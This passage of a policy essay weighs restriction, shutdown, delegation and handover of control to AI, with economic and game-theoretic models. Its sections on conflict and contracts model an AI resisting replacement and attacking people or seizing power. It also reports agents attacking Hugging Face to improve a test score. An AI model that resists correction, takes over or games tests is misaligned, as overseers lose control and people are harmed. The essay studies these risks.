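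The companies could still take back most of what they have delegated. If Anthropic stopped using Claude to write code, its engineers would work more slowly, but they could throw out bad code and go back to an earlier version. They could also rerun an agent's experiment if they had kept the data and settings. Taking work back gets harder as people write and understand less of the code.

A company that lets AI check AI's work can reverse that step too, as long as people keep examining a random sample of the approved studies. The sample has to be fairly large. If one approved study in a hundred contains a serious error, a sample of 50 has only a 39 per cent chance of including a flawed study, and a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 300. The people reading the studies must also be able to recognise the error.

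When AI has trained its successor, the developer can delete the new model and return to an older one, as long as it kept one it has good reason to trust and the new model's weights haven't left the developer's machines. The developer can also withdraw a released model that runs only on machines it controls, but it can't undo harm the model has already done.

People may be unable to take back control once they let AI run the things they would need to do so, including monitoring, the security of the weights, the allocation of computing power and the evaluation of the delegation itself. Under Greenblatt's full deference, the systems would keep reassessing whether delegation is going well and bring people back if that seemed better. But he thinks that if people had fallen far enough behind and had no way to slow down, letting the systems repair the problem could be safer than stopping them. By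 then, a government might still have the legal right to end the arrangement but have nobody able to take over the work.

Withdrawing one AI system doesn't necessarily return its work to people. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research with its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work it analysed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. A government that wanted people to do this work again would have to limit how all of a company's models are used in research.

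OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. That would be a good start, especially if outsiders assessed that progress. The law could also require developers to keep an older model they can go back to and enough researchers who can check a safety assessment without AI. Competing companies will be tempted to save money on those researchers, because in a normal week AI agents do the same work faster for a few dollars an hour.

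## What each stance assumes about AI's dependence on people

An AI agent that does a researcher's work for a few dollars an hour still depends on people to generate its electricity and make its chips. Some hopes for a safe future with AI rest on this dependence. Others rest on AI systems' goals staying tied to human interests, whether or not the systems need people. Restricting AI, shutting it down and handing it control rely on these hopes to different degrees, and a government can choose one of these policies without noticing what it has assumed.

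### Power, chips and repair

The simplest hope is that AI will spare people because it can't keep running without them. If an AI system killed everyone, power stations would soon run out of fuel and nobody would replace broken parts, so even a system that didn't care about people would have a reason to keep them alive.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) sorts AI systems by how a conflict with people would go. It classes today's systems as low-power because people can reliably control them, however much the systems' goals conflict with their own. A moderately powerful system would have some chance of escaping control but would risk a great deal by fighting. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from people.

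How long an AI system would need people depends on what it needs them for. A gas-fired power station needs fuel every day, but chips last for years. If 5 per cent of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, more than half would still work after 13 years. An AI system that could keep the power on would therefore have years to learn how to make chips, so the extreme difficulty of chipmaking protects people less than it seems to. Machines could do without people well before they did every job as well as people do, if they could keep enough power stations and computers running to go on improving.

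AI also depends on only some people, since mines, power stations and chip factories employ a small fraction of the world's eight billion. This dependence would not guarantee those workers good treatment, just as slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and still abused them.

Anyone who supports delegation because AI needs people is relying on a restraint that weakens as robots learn to do technicians' jobs. Restriction and shutdown instead depend on people controlling the supply of chips and electricity, which they could do even if the AI no longer needed their labour. For example, a person who could disconnect the data centre could shut the system down even if robots ran the power station. People might not be able to shut it down, however, if the station's technicians were human but took their orders and wages from the AI.

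Salib and Goldstein mention a drastic way to prolong this leverage. A "dead hand" system would destroy resources that AI values if AI took over, much as a Russian system of that name could reportedly launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders had died. But people depend on many of the same resources, so a false alarm would be disastrous.

### Trade and the price of an AI copy

People and machines might still trade even if machines were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. In the time it takes to make a repair, the AI could write 10 reports, but the person could write only one. If she makes a repair for the AI in exchange for five reports, both gain, because she gets five reports instead of the one she could have written, and the AI gives up five reports instead of ten.

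Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein, who draw on the economist Noah Smith, give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because she can earn $500 in that half hour.

But the lawyer can't copy herself. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $5 an hour, and that copy makes 10 repairs an hour, each repair costs 50 cents. Nobody will then pay a person more than that for a repair, so a person who makes one an hour can't earn more than 50 cents an hour. Writing reports would pay even less, because the copy produces those for 5 cents each. Both sides still gain from the trade, and the person can buy ten reports with an hour's wage, but that wage isn't enough to buy lunch.

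In this example, the most a person can earn in an hour is a tenth of what an hour of AI costs. She could earn up to $100 if chips were so scarce that an hour of AI cost $1,000, but only up to 10 cents if the price fell to $1. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but whether people can live on it depends on how scarce AI is. A government could raise this maximum by limiting the number of AI chips, though everyone would pay more for whatever AI produces.

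Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems can copy themselves, and expect chips or energy to limit the number of copies. People don't need chips to stay alive, so a system short of chips might pay them well to look after its servers. But people do need energy, and may use more of it per repair than a robot would. A human body uses about 100 watts day and night, so someone who makes eight repairs in an eight-hour day uses 300 watt-hours per repair, before counting the fuel used in farming. If an AI copy and its robot draw 1,000 watts and make ten repairs an hour, each repair takes 100 watt-hours. A system short of energy would therefore save energy by doing the repairs itself, and Salib and Goldstein think it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

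They also give reasons why human work might stay valuable for longer than people expect. People may remain better than robots at some delicate manual jobs, and AI systems trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain things. But a period of good wages would be weak evidence that human work will stay valuable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified model in which wages rise at first as machines take over tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them.

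Delegation relies on trade more than the other stances do, because people who have given up the decisions would still need an income and something to bargain with. Trade is a weak source of both when AI systems can be copied cheaply. People could live on dividends if they owned the machines, but only while courts and police protected their property from other owners, voters or AI systems that wanted it for something else.

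### How institutions could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues explain why such protection might not last. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they depend on them to function. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state or an economy that didn't need people. It would fade as AI replaced people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

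Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. In the economy, the process would start with competition. If a company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments does better than one that waits for a manager to decide, other companies have to follow. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the workers easier to replace. As wages shrink relative to the economy, human customers matter less, and more production serves machines. People might still live well while losing influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they couldn't afford necessities.

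Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a belief could become. This limit would weaken if AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a volatile personality, calling itself Sydney, that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, and developers then trained later models on this text. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models take on the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it so easily.

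States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending, a strike by half of them cuts its revenue by 40 per cent. If AI companies supply 90 per cent of the revenue instead, the same strike cuts it by only 5 per cent. Governments that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens for this reason. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated weapons might not, and AI surveillance could let a government break up a protest before it began. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, the laws might become too complicated for people to use without AI's help.

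Solving the problem in one area could make it worse in another. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, limit the influence that AI accumulates and strengthen people's control over institutions. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

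### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback loops that make things worse. People respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could likewise produce movements, conflicts and reversals before the technology arrives. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

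The local votes against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička, since people resisted while AI still depended heavily on them. But he shows only that people may change course, not that they will succeed. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes, votes and soldiers' refusals to become weaker means of resistance. Opposition is therefore more likely to work early, but it could backfire if employers respond to strikes by automating faster.

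Another objection is that people already own software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and they haven't lost power to it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists this as the main objection to the claim that decisions will pass to whoever makes them best. The objection is good for a route planner, because the driver still chooses the destination and can tell whether she has arrived, but weaker for a system that runs a company its owner doesn't understand. The same page quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compares people training AI much smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. He has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest applicant from one who is good at interviews.

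Norway is a more hopeful case, because it has remained a democracy even though its government earns a great deal from oil. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969, and its government still needs citizens to run the country. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, if those institutions were already in place.

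Restriction and shutdown both need governments that still answer to people, because somebody has to want the limits enforced. If a country hands control to AI first and plans to restrict it later if things go wrong, its citizens may no longer have the power to insist on those restrictions.

### Why people and AI might attack each other

An AI system may also have interests of its own, at least in the sense that it pursues goals its owner didn't choose. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider a moderately powerful system that can plan and predict what people will do. They make no claim about whether it would be conscious. Present law treats it as its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40 per cent of her goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can foresee this and, like the robot that fetches coffee, has a reason to resist.

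They model the conflict as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely. AI attacks by permanently preventing people from pursuing their goals. The pay-offs are:

| | People attack | People ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

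If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if they ignored each other. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

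A law against deleting AI systems could solve this only if a successful surprise attack were worth enough to leave both sides better off. People would still make the AI work for them but would treat it less badly. If the AI got 1,500 by obeying and people got 3,500, both would do better than they otherwise could, since the AI gets 1,000 from fighting and people get 3,000 from leaving it alone. But if the attack were worth only 3,999, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, which would leave them less than 2,999. They would do better to ignore it, and the AI would then attack.

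The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. Everything people gave it under such a law would come out of their own share, so they would be tempted to break the law later. If they expected AI to become stronger, they would be tempted to attack while they still could.

### How contracts are meant to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract in which people and AI agreed not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, if an AI system designed a vaccine in return for computing time, a court could make the owner of the computers provide it. Property rights would let the system keep what it earned.

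In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack. The longer both expect to go on trading, the more they would lose by fighting. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking too. Legal rights make peace possible, and Salib and Goldstein hope that granting those rights would also signal that people intend to keep the peace.

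Their calculation ignores the chance that trade will end. They say discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total gain from trade is 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so an attack worth 5,000 is better. Trade is better only if the chance that any given trade is the last is below 0.06 per cent. An AI system that expected to stop needing human labour soon would have little reason to put off an attack.

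Even then, the destruction a war would cause might deter the AI. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40 per cent. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it could expect 76 per cent from fighting, and people could keep at most 24 per cent in a peaceful split. If the AI could also win without destroying anything, people could keep at most 5 per cent.

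Property could also help AI become that strong, since a system that owns money can buy computers or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and would not give it rights to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. People would still have to be able to inspect the system and enforce these restrictions.

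*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay sympathetic to the proposal, objects that a game with two players and two moves leaves out too much. In July 2026, for instance, some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while others refused, and the two companies had different interests. The agents were mostly trying to get a better score on a test, so property rights probably would not have given them a reason to stop. Contract rights are better suited to systems with long-term plans, and those systems could also do the most harm.

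### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists Tennessee as another state with such a law and counts bills in twelve states altogether. Without legal personhood, an AI system ordinarily can't own property or sue in its own name, so these laws rule out what Salib and Goldstein propose.

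Some of the laws deny personhood to more than AI. Idaho's also excludes animals and the environment, and Utah's excludes weather and plants. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator, as saying that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, says AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. The comparison doesn't fit an AI that can leave where its owner put it and break into another company's servers.

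The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would also declare AI systems nonsentient. A legislature can decide who may own property but not whether a machine can feel, so the law would treat AI systems as nonsentient even if they turned out to be sentient.

A better argument for these laws concerns responsibility. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein's systems would own property, but might not own enough to cover the damage they cause. A company could give an AI trucking business $10,000 and let it operate trucks that might cause $2 million of damage. If the law held only the AI business liable, the victims could recover at most $10,000.

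Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, considers two reasons to grant legal personhood. It can be useful, as it is for corporations, or a being can deserve it for its own sake, as people do. He concludes that most legal systems could grant it to AI today, but that none has to and none should. Unlike AI systems, corporations consist of people whom a court can hold responsible, and he sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious.

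He sets out four options for governments. They could reserve personhood for people and their institutions, as the American states have done. They could ban self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let AI act for people, but not in its own name, in limited fields such as trading. Or they could agree on an international charter to coordinate their rules. The third option would change little, because software can already make contracts for its owner. It would also leave the conflict in Salib and Goldstein's game unsolved, because the owner would keep the proceeds and could still delete the system.

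Chesterman would keep AI as property for now but leave open whether it should stay property. That seems wiser than a permanent exclusion, since a legislature can't know what AI will be like in twenty years. Salib and Goldstein would reply that rights must be in place before a dangerous system has to choose between trading and fighting. But granting rights too early would let companies avoid responsibility for systems that aren't dangerous enough to need a peace settlement.

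### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of AI much cleverer than they are. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building something like a mother's instincts into it. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, who gets up at night for it even though she could ignore it.

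The baby has no labour to sell and can't threaten its mother. She looks after it because its welfare is one of her own goals. Hinton's proposal would therefore still work if AI needed nothing from people, unlike trade or contract rights. But it depends entirely on getting the AI's goals right, and Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically. Evolution shaped parental care over millions of years in animals whose young carry their genes, and AI training has no obvious equivalent.

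Parents also overrule their children. In the off-switch game, the system defers to a person who knows something it doesn't, but a mother takes the scissors away from her child because she knows better. An AI with a parent's care might keep people healthy and safe while refusing to let them take risks or switch it off. Children grow up and make their own decisions, but humanity might never catch up with such a system. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Parents usually care most about their own children, so it would matter whether the AI cared for everyone or only for its owner's family, customers or country.

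### Which stances survive without these assumptions

A stance can lose either kind of dependence, or both. The table lists the two kinds of shutdown separately.

| Stance | What it relies on | If AI stops needing people | If AI's goals aren't tied to human interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development in advance | Governments that control chips and still answer to people | Survives if the halt comes first | Survives, because nobody builds the system |
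| Restriction | Inspectors, safeguards and control over chips and power | Weakens once AI can get these without people | Can survive while the safeguards hold |
| Switching off a running system | People who can cut the power and are willing to | Survives only if people still control the supply | Fails if the system can prevent it |
| Delegation with contract rights | Human work or resources that AI wants, and courts | Fails once trade is worth less than an attack | Can survive, since the rights are meant for this case |
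| Handover | AI that keeps caring about people | Can survive | Fails |

Handing control to AI is the riskiest stance if the AI has bad goals, because people could no longer correct it. Cheap human labour wouldn't protect them, and neither would a law that the AI had no reason to obey. If the AI had good goals, people could in principle be safe even after it stopped needing them, as Hinton hopes. But if it cared only about its owners, everyone else would be in much the same position as if it cared about nobody.

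Contract rights are meant for AI that has goals of its own but still wants something from people. A government that chose them would have to know roughly when the AI would stop wanting anything from people, and the AI would probably know sooner. Restriction could make AI depend on people for longer by limiting chips and keeping power stations under human control. Once a system neither needed people nor cared about them, and was strong enough to take what it wanted, no bargain or off switch would be reliable. A government that thought such a system possible would have to act while people still controlled the chips to stop anyone from building it.
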